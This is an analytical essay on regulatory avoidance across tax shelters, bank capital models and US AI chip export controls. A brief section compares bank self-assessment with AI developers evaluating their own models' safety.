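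DOTAS gave the Treasury time to close schemes before many people had used them, but promoters kept producing new ones. The National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and that the tax authority had about 41,000 open cases from marketed schemes. Users could keep the disputed money while their cases were open. From 2014 the authority could require them to pay before the dispute was settled, which removed much of the benefit of delay.

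### Narrow fixes and broad doctrines

The legal scholar David Weisbach predicted in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters* (2001) that disclosure would do little. He was replying to Peter Canellos, a tax lawyer who thought that courts could already tell shelters from real business. Canellos believed people bought shelters because they were unlikely to get caught and lost little if they were. He therefore thought that disclosure and higher penalties, which raise p and F in the cost model, would be enough, and he wanted to leave the substance of the law alone.

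Weisbach answered that many shelters worked even when courts examined them. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings institution swapped mortgage interests for nearly equivalent ones to claim a loss without any real change in its position, and the Supreme Court allowed the loss. In other cases Congress had to pass a law to undo the result. If a shelter is lawful, disclosing it only helps the government ban it sooner.

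Each ban also creates business for shelter designers, because clients who relied on the banned scheme need a new one. Weisbach credits this point to the legal scholar Joseph Bankman. Every narrow fix also makes the tax code longer, which burdens people who never bought a shelter and gives designers more provisions to combine. Weisbach preferred a broad standard that would let courts disallow a transaction even if it satisfied the detailed rules.

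KPMG's shelters fit Bankman's point, since the firm moved from FLIP to OPIS and then to BLIPS. The IRS also kept adding to its list of suspect transactions. In December 2003 it added a scheme that created losses by assigning currency options to a charity, as its paper *"Notice 2003-81" Tax Shelter* (2005) explains.

Canellos has the better case on Son of BOSS itself, however. In *David B. Greenberg v. Commissioner*, the U.S. Tax Court remarks that it has consistently held that such deals do not work. Existing doctrine could defeat the shelter, and the IRS's main difficulties were finding it and assessing the tax in time. Weisbach doubted that most shelters depended on concealment, because a public company must file a schedule reconciling its accounts with its tax return, where a large artificial loss will show up. He conceded that individuals file no such schedule, and Son of BOSS was sold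 mainly to wealthy individuals.

The main objection to a broad standard is that it makes the law hard to predict. A company may finance a factory with a loan instead of new shares because interest is deductible and dividends are not. Nobody regards this as abuse, even though tax may be the only reason for the choice. Canellos feared that a stronger doctrine would upset ordinary transactions like this one, whose tax treatment depends on fine distinctions of form. His concern had some support. According to the Senate staff, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation found that judges had applied the existing doctrines inconsistently. Weisbach replied that detailed rules could still govern common transactions, and the standard could be reserved for cases where the rules gave perverse results.

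In 2010 Congress wrote one of these doctrines, economic substance, into the tax code. A transaction now passes only if, apart from its effects on federal income tax, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. BLIPS would fail, because KPMG knew that clients had only a remote chance of a profit before tax. A taxpayer who fails the test pays a 20% penalty, or 40% for an undisclosed transaction, and a lawyer's letter is no defence. But Congress left the courts to decide when the test applies, so some of the unpredictability remains.

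Britain adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013 and kept it narrow to limit the problem. The rule applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must first ask an independent panel for its opinion. These limits protect ordinary tax planning but probably also leave many aggressive schemes outside the rule.

### The Danish audit experiment

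All of these measures rely on taxpayers and promoters to report themselves, or on the tax authority to find them if they don't. Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured what happens when a third party reports the income instead. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they have paid each taxpayer, and the authority enters these figures on the taxpayer's return in advance. Taxpayers must add other income themselves, such as profits from self-employment.

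The researchers worked with the Danish tax authority on a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers. They randomly chose half for a thorough audit of their 2006 returns, and the authority did not audit the other half. The next year, the authority sent letters to randomly selected employees in both halves. Some letters said that the recipient would certainly be audited, others said that half of the recipients would be, and a control group got no letter.

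The auditors found that taxpayers had understated income reported by third parties by about 0.3%, and self-reported income by roughly 40%. Overall evasion was only around 2% because third parties reported about 95% of all income. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year. Neither affected third-party-reported income, which taxpayers were already declaring almost in full.

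The researchers found that even taxpayers with a lot of self-reported income almost never understated income that third parties had reported. The source of the information therefore seems to matter more than any difference in honesty between self-employed people and employees. The results also support Sandmo's reply to the critics of his model, that third-party reports make detection almost certain whatever the audit rate.

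The gap between the two kinds of income may be even wider than the figures suggest, since an audit can miss cash payments that left no trace. Third-party reports also fail if the payer and the recipient collude, for example by agreeing on a low official wage and paying the rest in cash. This is hard in a large firm, because many employees would have to keep the secret, and a firm that understates its wage bill also loses a deduction from its taxable profit. The banks and law firms in Son of BOSS were third parties as well, but their fees depended on the shelter going ahead. It is less clear whether anyone comparable to a Danish employer holds information about an AI developer.

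### Bank deposits that moved between havens

Danish banks reported their customers' interest to the tax authority, but for decades banks in tax havens would not. In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against havens that refused to exchange information. To escape the blacklist, a haven had to sign at least 12 treaties with other countries, and havens signed more than 300 that year. Under these treaties, havens had to provide information only on request. A tax authority had to name a taxpayer and explain its suspicions, so it needed to know a good deal already.

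Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested how treaties between havens and savers' home countries affected deposits, using Bank for International Settlements data on what each country's residents held in each haven's banks. After a haven signed a treaty with a saver's country, deposits from that country fell by about 11% compared with deposits that no treaty covered. The money moved to havens that had no treaty with the saver's country, and the study did not find that it went home. Havens that signed the fewest treaties gained deposits at the expense of the others.

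The treaty threshold had the same design flaw as Sweden's transaction tax, in that it left a close substitute available. A haven could sign the required 12 treaties and still offer secrecy to most of the world. The data also probably miss some evasion because they assign a deposit to the country of its immediate owner. An account that a German holds through a Panamanian company, for example, counts as Panamanian.

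The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, replaced requests for account information with automatic exchange between tax authorities. Banks in participating countries identify customers who are tax residents elsewhere, as well as the people who control certain shell companies. Every year, they report account balances and income to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the countries where those people are tax residents. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now participate.

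Two early studies linked automatic exchange of information to a fall in deposits. *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) put the fall at 22%, while *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimated 11.5%. The second study also found signs that money had moved to the United States, which has not joined the standard. The United States requires foreign banks to report on American customers under its own law but sends less information in return.

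Deposits are an imperfect measure of evasion, because an owner may start declaring an account without moving the money. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that about a quarter of the world's offshore financial wealth now escapes tax, compared with nearly all of it about a decade earlier. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, evasion has fallen far more than deposits have.

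The standard covers financial accounts but not real estate, so some owners have moved their money into property instead. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, found that purchases of British property through haven companies rose after countries committed to the standard. They estimate that about a quarter of the money that left havens in response went into real estate. Other owners may have misled the bank about where they live. Langenmayr and Zyska (2023), in *Escaping the Exchange of Information*, found that when a country began to sell citizenship, haven deposits in the name of its residents increased. A saver with a passport from such a country can claim to live there, and the bank then reports to the wrong government.

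## Bank capital rules and the banks' own risk models

Danish banks report their customers' interest reliably, partly because they gain nothing by getting it wrong. Banks have more at stake when they report on themselves. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, large banks use their own estimates of how risky their loans are to calculate how much capital they must hold, so lower estimates save them money.

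### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from shareholders rather than depositors or other lenders, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with 100 of loans, 92 of deposits and 8 of capital can lose up to 8 before its depositors, or the government that insures them, lose anything. Shareholders often want less capital than is good for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout pass some of the losses to others. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

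The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988), or Basel I, set minimum capital standards that the central banks of the G10 countries agreed to apply by the end of 1992. Basel I gave each group of assets a risk weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and had to hold capital of at least 8% of the total. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so $100 of corporate loans required at least $8 of capital, while $100 of assets with a weight of 20% required at least $1.60.

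### Loans moved into conduits

A bank could reduce the 8 percent capital requirement on its loans to almost nothing by moving them into a conduit, a separate company it set up to hold them. The conduit paid for the loans by selling commercial paper, a short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days. The loans ran for three to five years, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors, mainly money market funds, bought the paper because the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

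The capital charge depended on the wording of that promise. If the bank promised to pay whatever happened to the loans, regulators treated the promise as a credit guarantee and charged the full 8. If it promised to pay only while the loans were not in default, they treated it as a liquidity guarantee, a short-term credit line with no credit risk, and at first charged nothing.

Banks then wrote the definition of default so that the difference hardly mattered. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains that the contracts usually tied default to a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Investors who saw bad news could decline to renew and collect their money from the bank weeks before the loans counted as in default.

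| Where the 100 of corporate loans is | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | 8 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 8 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US before 2004 | 0 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US from 2004 | 0.8 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, Basel II standard approach | 1.6 |

Most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5% to 10% of their assets, so the real saving was slightly smaller than the table shows.

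The capital saving was public knowledge by 2003, when the rating agency Moody's explained it in a guide to the market. American accounting rule-makers, alarmed by the collapse of the energy company Enron, had by then moved to put conduits back on the banks' balance sheets. But in July 2004 the bank regulators permanently allowed banks to leave these assets out of their risk-weighted total, and set the capital charge at a tenth of the normal one. Conduit paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

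Acharya and colleagues offer evidence that capital rules drove this growth. Banks with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees, which saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Conduits would also have lost money without the exemption, since they earned about 0.1% of assets a year and holding full capital would have cost about 0.4%. However, the 0.1% figure comes from only two banks that published it.

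On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Investors began to refuse new conduit paper, and the amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December. Almost all the risk came back to the sponsors. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of the defaulted paper had a liquidity guarantee. Nobody published what the conduits' assets lost, so the researchers assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, the sponsors would have lost $68 billion or $204 billion, about three quarters of it on conduits that commercial banks had set up. Outside investors would have lost between $2 billion and $5 billion.

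For some banks the sums exceeded their capital. Citigroup had $93 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007 and $91 billion of core regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion of paper and $31 billion of capital.

### How internal ratings set capital

Basel I had another weakness, which its successor was meant to cure. All corporate loans carried the same charge, so a bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to weaker companies. Basel II let banks choose between a standard approach, much like the old one, and an internal-ratings approach, which works as follows:

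1. The bank builds a statistical model from past defaults. The model uses figures from a company's accounts and sometimes judgements, such as how good its managers are.
2. The model gives each borrower a probability of default within the next year. A loan officer can overrule the result, but frequent overruling may lead the supervisor to ask for a new model.
3. A formula in the regulations turns this probability into a risk weight. It also uses the likely loss if the borrower defaults, the amount owed at that point and the length of the loan. In the simpler version of the approach the regulator supplies standard values for these, and in the advanced version the bank estimates them too.
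4. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and by 8%.

With the regulator's standard values, a default probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of 65%, so a bank must hold 5.2 of capital against an unsecured loan of 100. At 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank must hold 6.1. The risk weight rises fastest when the default probability is low, so a small cut in a low estimate saves more capital than a cut of the same amount in a high one.

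The supervisor has to approve each model before the bank can use it to set capital. In Germany the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year after that. But a supervisor can observe only whether a borrower defaulted, not the borrower's true chance of default, and one borrower's outcome is little help in judging whether 0.38% or 0.54% was the better estimate. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

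### What happened to German loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether the new approach changed banks' estimates, using its gradual introduction in Germany. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 large ones adopted internal ratings, and supervisors approved their loan portfolios one at a time over several years. During this period, these banks estimated default probabilities for all their corporate loans, but the estimates affected capital only in the approved portfolios. Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved portfolio and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the same probability that the company would default within a year.

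For the same company in the same year, estimates in the approved portfolios were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, undoing that reduction would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers in the approved portfolios defaulted than the banks had predicted. In the waiting portfolios, the predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Underestimation was greatest for the loans that looked safest, where it saved the most capital. The table divides the approved portfolios into four groups with equal numbers of loans.

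| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Capital per 100 of unsecured loans, from the bank's estimates | Capital per 100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76% more than they had to hold. About €24 billion of this was for the safest-looking group.

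Banks with less capital also gave the same company a lower default probability than better-capitalised banks did. This fits a motive to save capital, but it doesn't show how the low estimates came about. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio gained approval, a change supervisors would have noticed. The error was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a new borrower, but do not accuse any bank of fraud. Loan data alone cannot show whether banks chose the more hopeful of two defensible judgements, which would be avoidance, or knowingly entered false figures, which would be evasion.

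The low estimates may also have a fairly innocent explanation. If a company borrows from whichever bank rates it safest, the estimates on new loans will come disproportionately from models that are too optimistic about that borrower. The researchers reply that the banks charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier. But the credit register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The evidence that the banks knew these loans were riskier is therefore weaker than the evidence that their estimates were too low.

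German supervisors had examined these models closely, but they may have missed the problem because they assessed one model at a time, and a single model may produce few defaults. In the group of borrowers that looked safest, the banks predicted on average that 0.06% would default in a year, but 0.53% did. If a model covers 200 such borrowers, the predicted rate implies about one default every eight years, and the true rate about one a year. Even at the true rate, there is roughly a one in three chance of no default in a given year, so a supervisor might wait several years for convincing evidence. The researchers had more evidence because they could pool data from all 45 banks. They cannot rule out that banks had captured their supervisors, but limited data and hundreds of models to check might be enough to explain the failure.

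The underestimation seemed smaller for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, which supervisors could compare with the bank's figure. This resembles the effect of third-party reporting on Danish taxpayers. The evidence is weak, though, because only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating.

### Trading losses and scarce capital

A bank's estimate of its trading risk is easier to check, because the results arrive daily. Banks report a value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of trading days. If the figure is $100 million at 99% confidence, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, so the expected number of days with losses above it stays the same.

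Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A perfect model would produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but the rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009, then fell to 0.15 in 2010–2013.

The crisis surprised many honest modellers, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, roughly tripling the usual number. The link was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Reported risk also responded less to recent market volatility when equity was low, which suggests these banks chose milder assumptions.

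Regulators try to discourage such choices by counting breaches over the past year. A bank must hold capital of at least three times its ten-day value-at-risk, and the multiplier rises in steps from three to four as the count goes from five to ten. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $400 million and it reports $300 million. It then holds $900 million of capital instead of $1,200 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it should expect about ten breaches a year, which would raise the multiplier to four and its capital to $1,200 million. The penalty therefore only restores the capital that an honest report would have required from the start. By then the bank may have got through the period when raising capital was most expensive. It will also face closer scrutiny, which is a further penalty.

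That cost allows another test of the incentive explanation. A bank with four breaches wants to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of that cost. Banks just above the line between four and five breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This supports the incentive explanation if models on the two sides of the line are about equally good. But a bank that has just had five breaches may simply have a worse model, and a sample of 16 banks leaves few cases near the line.

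*Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) examined banks' risk models using hand-collected data and found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative method of simulating losses reported less market risk but actually had more.

### The case for internal models

The old flat weights had flaws too, so these findings do not show that they were better. A flat weight requires as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for one to a company in trouble, which rewards banks for making the riskier loan. Banks built the conduits under Basel I, which did not use their internal credit models to set capital requirements. Flat weights can also be badly wrong for years. Regulators gave eurozone government bonds a weight of zero, so banks held no capital against them when several governments ran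 into difficulty in 2009 and 2010.

Behn and colleagues also found that the approved German models were better than those awaiting approval at telling which borrowers would default, but the approved models underestimated the overall level of risk. As the reform intended, banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending most to borrowers with low estimated risk. Their lending grew by about 9% relative to that of other banks. Nobody has shown whether the benefit of this extra lending outweighed the harm from lower capital.

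The researchers favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They present strong evidence of the models' failings, but they do not test simpler rules. If internal models rank borrowers usefully but underestimate the level of risk, it would make sense to keep the ranking and have someone other than the bank set a minimum level.

### Limits on what a model can save

Basel III, the revision that followed the financial crisis, was designed to do roughly this. It keeps internal models but narrows the banks' choices and limits how much the models can lower their capital requirements.

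A leverage ratio compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. If a model gives 100 of loans a weight of 20%, the bank needs 1.6 of capital, but a minimum leverage ratio of, say, 3% would require 3 regardless of the model's output, so the bank can't reduce that requirement by understating risk. It still has a reason to fill its balance sheet with risky assets, since these require no more capital than safe ones, and it can try to move assets off the balance sheet.

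American banks did that before the crisis. They already had to pass a leverage test, and the new accounting rule would have counted conduit assets in it. The rule exempted a bank that sold the conduit's expected loss to someone else. Because past defaults were rare, the expected loss was only 0.1% of the assets by one estimate. Banks sold notes covering that loss and kept the risk of a larger one. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way, and less than $1 billion of conduit assets remained on its balance sheet.

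The output floor limits the models' results by requiring a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If it applied to the safest-looking German loans alone, with the flat 100% weight, it would require 5.8 of capital per 100 of unsecured loans, compared with the 1.9 that the banks' estimates gave and the 6.1 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans in the safest-looking group and 100 in the riskiest. Under its models, the bank needs 1.9 + 13.5 = 15.4 of capital. The floor requires only 11.6, so it has no effect, even though actual defaults implied 20.4.

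Neither limit tests whether the capital itself is sound. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 capital exercise by the European Banking Authority and found that banks raised their regulatory capital substantially by changing the adjustments that the rules apply to it, with no matching rise in book equity or fall in risk. The size of the effect varied between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

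National differences matter because the Basel agreements have no legal force until a country puts them into its own law. In 2007 several European banks had moved to Basel II, while American commercial banks still operated under Basel I.

### Stress tests and resident examiners

In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor chooses a hypothetical recession, specifying how far unemployment rises and house prices fall, and calculates whether the bank would have enough capital to survive it. This addresses a weakness in value-at-risk models, which usually draw on one to three years of past data and so tend to show low risk after a calm period. The bank no longer chooses the conditions it is tested under, although the supervisor still needs the bank's data on its loans.

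Behn and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for supervisors to write all the models. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. A bank that knows the supervisor's model can look for loans whose risk the model underestimates. A supervisor can keep the details of its model secret or change the scenario each year, but this makes it harder for banks to plan, much as a broad anti-avoidance standard does for taxpayers.

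Resident examiners work inside a large bank year-round, like outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. They can compare the capital model with the bank's other decisions. German supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans. An examiner who asked for them might have noticed that the bank charged some supposedly safe borrowers the rates of risky ones. But examiners may come to share the bank's view of its risks, and few will know the models as well as the people who built them.

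Inspecting loans directly can reveal losses that the reported figures miss. In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed the assets of 25 German banks, which held most of the loans in the study by Behn and colleagues. Afterwards the banks had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans, or 0.5% of their corporate lending. The increase tended to be larger at banks that used internal ratings for more of their loans.

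### Default records and AI risk

An AI developer that assesses its own models is in a similar position to these banks. California's SB 53 requires developers to write their own safety frameworks. The developer chooses the tests, holds the results and may have to delay a profitable product if it finds a serious danger. Judging by the German evidence, bias probably enters through many small judgements about new cases, such as whether an ambiguous test result counts as a warning, and a reviewer who checks only the written method would not see it.

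Banks, however, have default records. The German study covers about 238,000 yearly observations of loans under internal ratings, and a trading desk tests its value-at-risk about 250 times a year. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 0.06% per model per year when it is really 0.53%, the same error as in the safest-looking German loans. A regulator that watched ten such models for ten years would still have a 59% chance of seeing no disaster, and if one did happen, the correction would come too late to prevent it.

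Less serious AI failures happen often enough to be counted. A developer could predict how often users will get past a safeguard, or how often an AI agent will exceed its permissions, and a regulator could compare the prediction with the number of cases, as bank regulators do with trading losses. But the cases would mostly be recorded in the developer's own logs. When a company defaults on a bank loan, by contrast, its other lenders usually find out, because their contracts treat that as a default on their loans too.

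## United States export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In the preamble to its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the restrictions by citing China's use of advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Officials who enforce such restrictions often do not know where a chip is a year after its sale, or who is using it.

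Developers train large AI models on thousands of AI chips at once, so fewer or slower chips mean smaller models or longer training. BIS published its limits, and Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, openly changed its products to stay within them. Resale and rental of chips abroad were much harder to observe.

### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for China. Processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox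 Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives that limit as 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's speed.

Interconnect speed matters because training splits a model across many chips, which must keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. Nvidia could cut either processing performance or interconnect speed, and it cut interconnect speed because that hurt customers less. The A800, which appeared in November 2022, was an A100 with its interconnect reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was a version of the newer H100 with its interconnect reduced from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both kept the processing performance of the originals.

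The redesign was lawful and public. Nvidia announced that the A800 met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. BIS had warned Nvidia by letter in August 2022, which gave it a head start. Whether the redesign counts as avoidance depends on the purpose of the limit. Nvidia could reasonably say that a performance limit permits anything below it. BIS took a different view a year later. According to Export Compliance Daily, it said that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

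In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and began requiring a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also required one for many slower chips with a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring at least 2,400 needed a licence if its density was 1.6 or more, and a chip scoring at least 1,600 needed one if its density was 3.2 or more. The density test makes it harder to sell several small, fast chips in place of one large one.

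Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, just below both thresholds. For training, it had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance. But Nvidia could restore the full interconnect speed, which the rules no longer restricted, and it gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100 had. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model generates text, so the H20 was much better for running models than its score suggested.

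In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 and chips that matched its memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on inventory it could no longer sell. By August the administration had agreed to license H20 exports in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

| Rule | Limit or terms for China | Nvidia's chip | Chip's figures | Months from rule to chip |
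|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence if score is 4,800 or more and interconnect is 600 GB/s or more | A800 | Score 4,992; interconnect 400 GB/s | 1 |
| October 2022 | Same | H800 | Score about 15,800; interconnect 400 GB/s | 5 |
| October 2023 | Licence if score is 4,800 or more, or lower with high density | H20 | Score 2,368; density about 2.9; interconnect 900 GB/s | 1 to first reports, about 4 to first orders |
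| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or interconnect speed | H20, under licence | As above | 4, with no redesign |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review if score is below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | H200, under licence | Score about 15,800; memory 4,800 GB/s | Already on sale elsewhere |

BIS took longer to respond to each redesign than Nvidia took to redesign its chips after each rule. The A800 was on the market for about eleven months before BIS changed the measure, and the H20 for more than a year. Edward Kane described a similar cycle of regulation and avoidance in banking, in which the regulated firms moved faster than the regulators.

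### From refusal to licensed sales

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20. BIS also set the new limit, 21,000, just above the scores of chips that American companies already made. AMD's MI325X, which Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) names alongside the H200, scores about 20,900.

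Under the licence conditions in the Federal Register, a company could ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The government also charged a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

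Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing had also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting that Financial Express cites.

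### The computer limits of the 1990s

American officials had already used a performance score in the 1990s to control exports of powerful computers. The score, called "composite theoretical performance", measured how many million operations a machine could in theory perform each second. From 1996 a civilian buyer in China could generally get a computer scoring up to 7,000 without a licence. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that by 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000, about 27 times as high.

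That limit lost its effect mainly through technical progress rather than deliberate evasion. But buyers could also get around it by linking several cheaper machines that were each below the limit, because it scored machines individually. The interconnect limit of 2022 addressed this problem better, although it also gave Nvidia a second specification it could reduce to stay within the rules.

### Resale and ownership

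BIS could read the A800's specifications in a product sheet, but it had no comparable source for what happened to an H100 after a distributor in Singapore or Malaysia bought it. A sale may be lawful when the chip leaves the United States, and the breach may come months later, when the buyer resells the chip to a company in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, extended the licence requirement to a long list of other countries because the agency feared that chips would be diverted to China. The agency would normally approve these licences unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Approval therefore depends on who owns the buyer, which an exporter or an official can find hard to establish.

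Ownership rules also limit the reach of the Entity List, the government's list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. For years a listed company's subsidiary could usually buy freely unless BIS had listed it too. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. A company 49% owned by listed parties was still outside the rule, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. About six weeks later, the government suspended this rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

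### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It relied on press investigations and other public evidence of the trade, and the wide range suggests how incomplete that evidence is.

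The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the deals that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the government tightened controls on the H20. If a server with eight chips cost about $500,000, that would be about 16,000 chips, or 64,000 a year at the same pace. This is less than half of the think tank's middle estimate, but the newspaper counted only sales it had evidence for, so its figure is a minimum.

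Court cases give firmer evidence about a smaller part of the trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had exported or tried to export. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) that draws partly on NBC. If the allegations are true, this case alone involved more than twice the sum that the Financial Times found for the whole trade over three months, which would suggest that the lower estimates of smuggling are too low.

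The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts cited security concerns about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export controls.

BIS has few staff to look for diverted chips. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and for much of that time a single officer covered Southeast Asia. The chance of detecting diversion depends heavily on how many warehouses and data centres these officers can visit.

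### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. It could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, while the chips stayed where the exporter had said they would be. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that guidance as widely cited.

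*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China. But buyers who could apparently rent computing power lawfully had less reason to risk smuggling. Renting was a form of regulatory arbitrage, since a rented chip provides the same computing power as an owned one.

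The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in November 2026 with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives access to a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts to serve such customers. Data centres already serving them had 90 days to obtain a licence.

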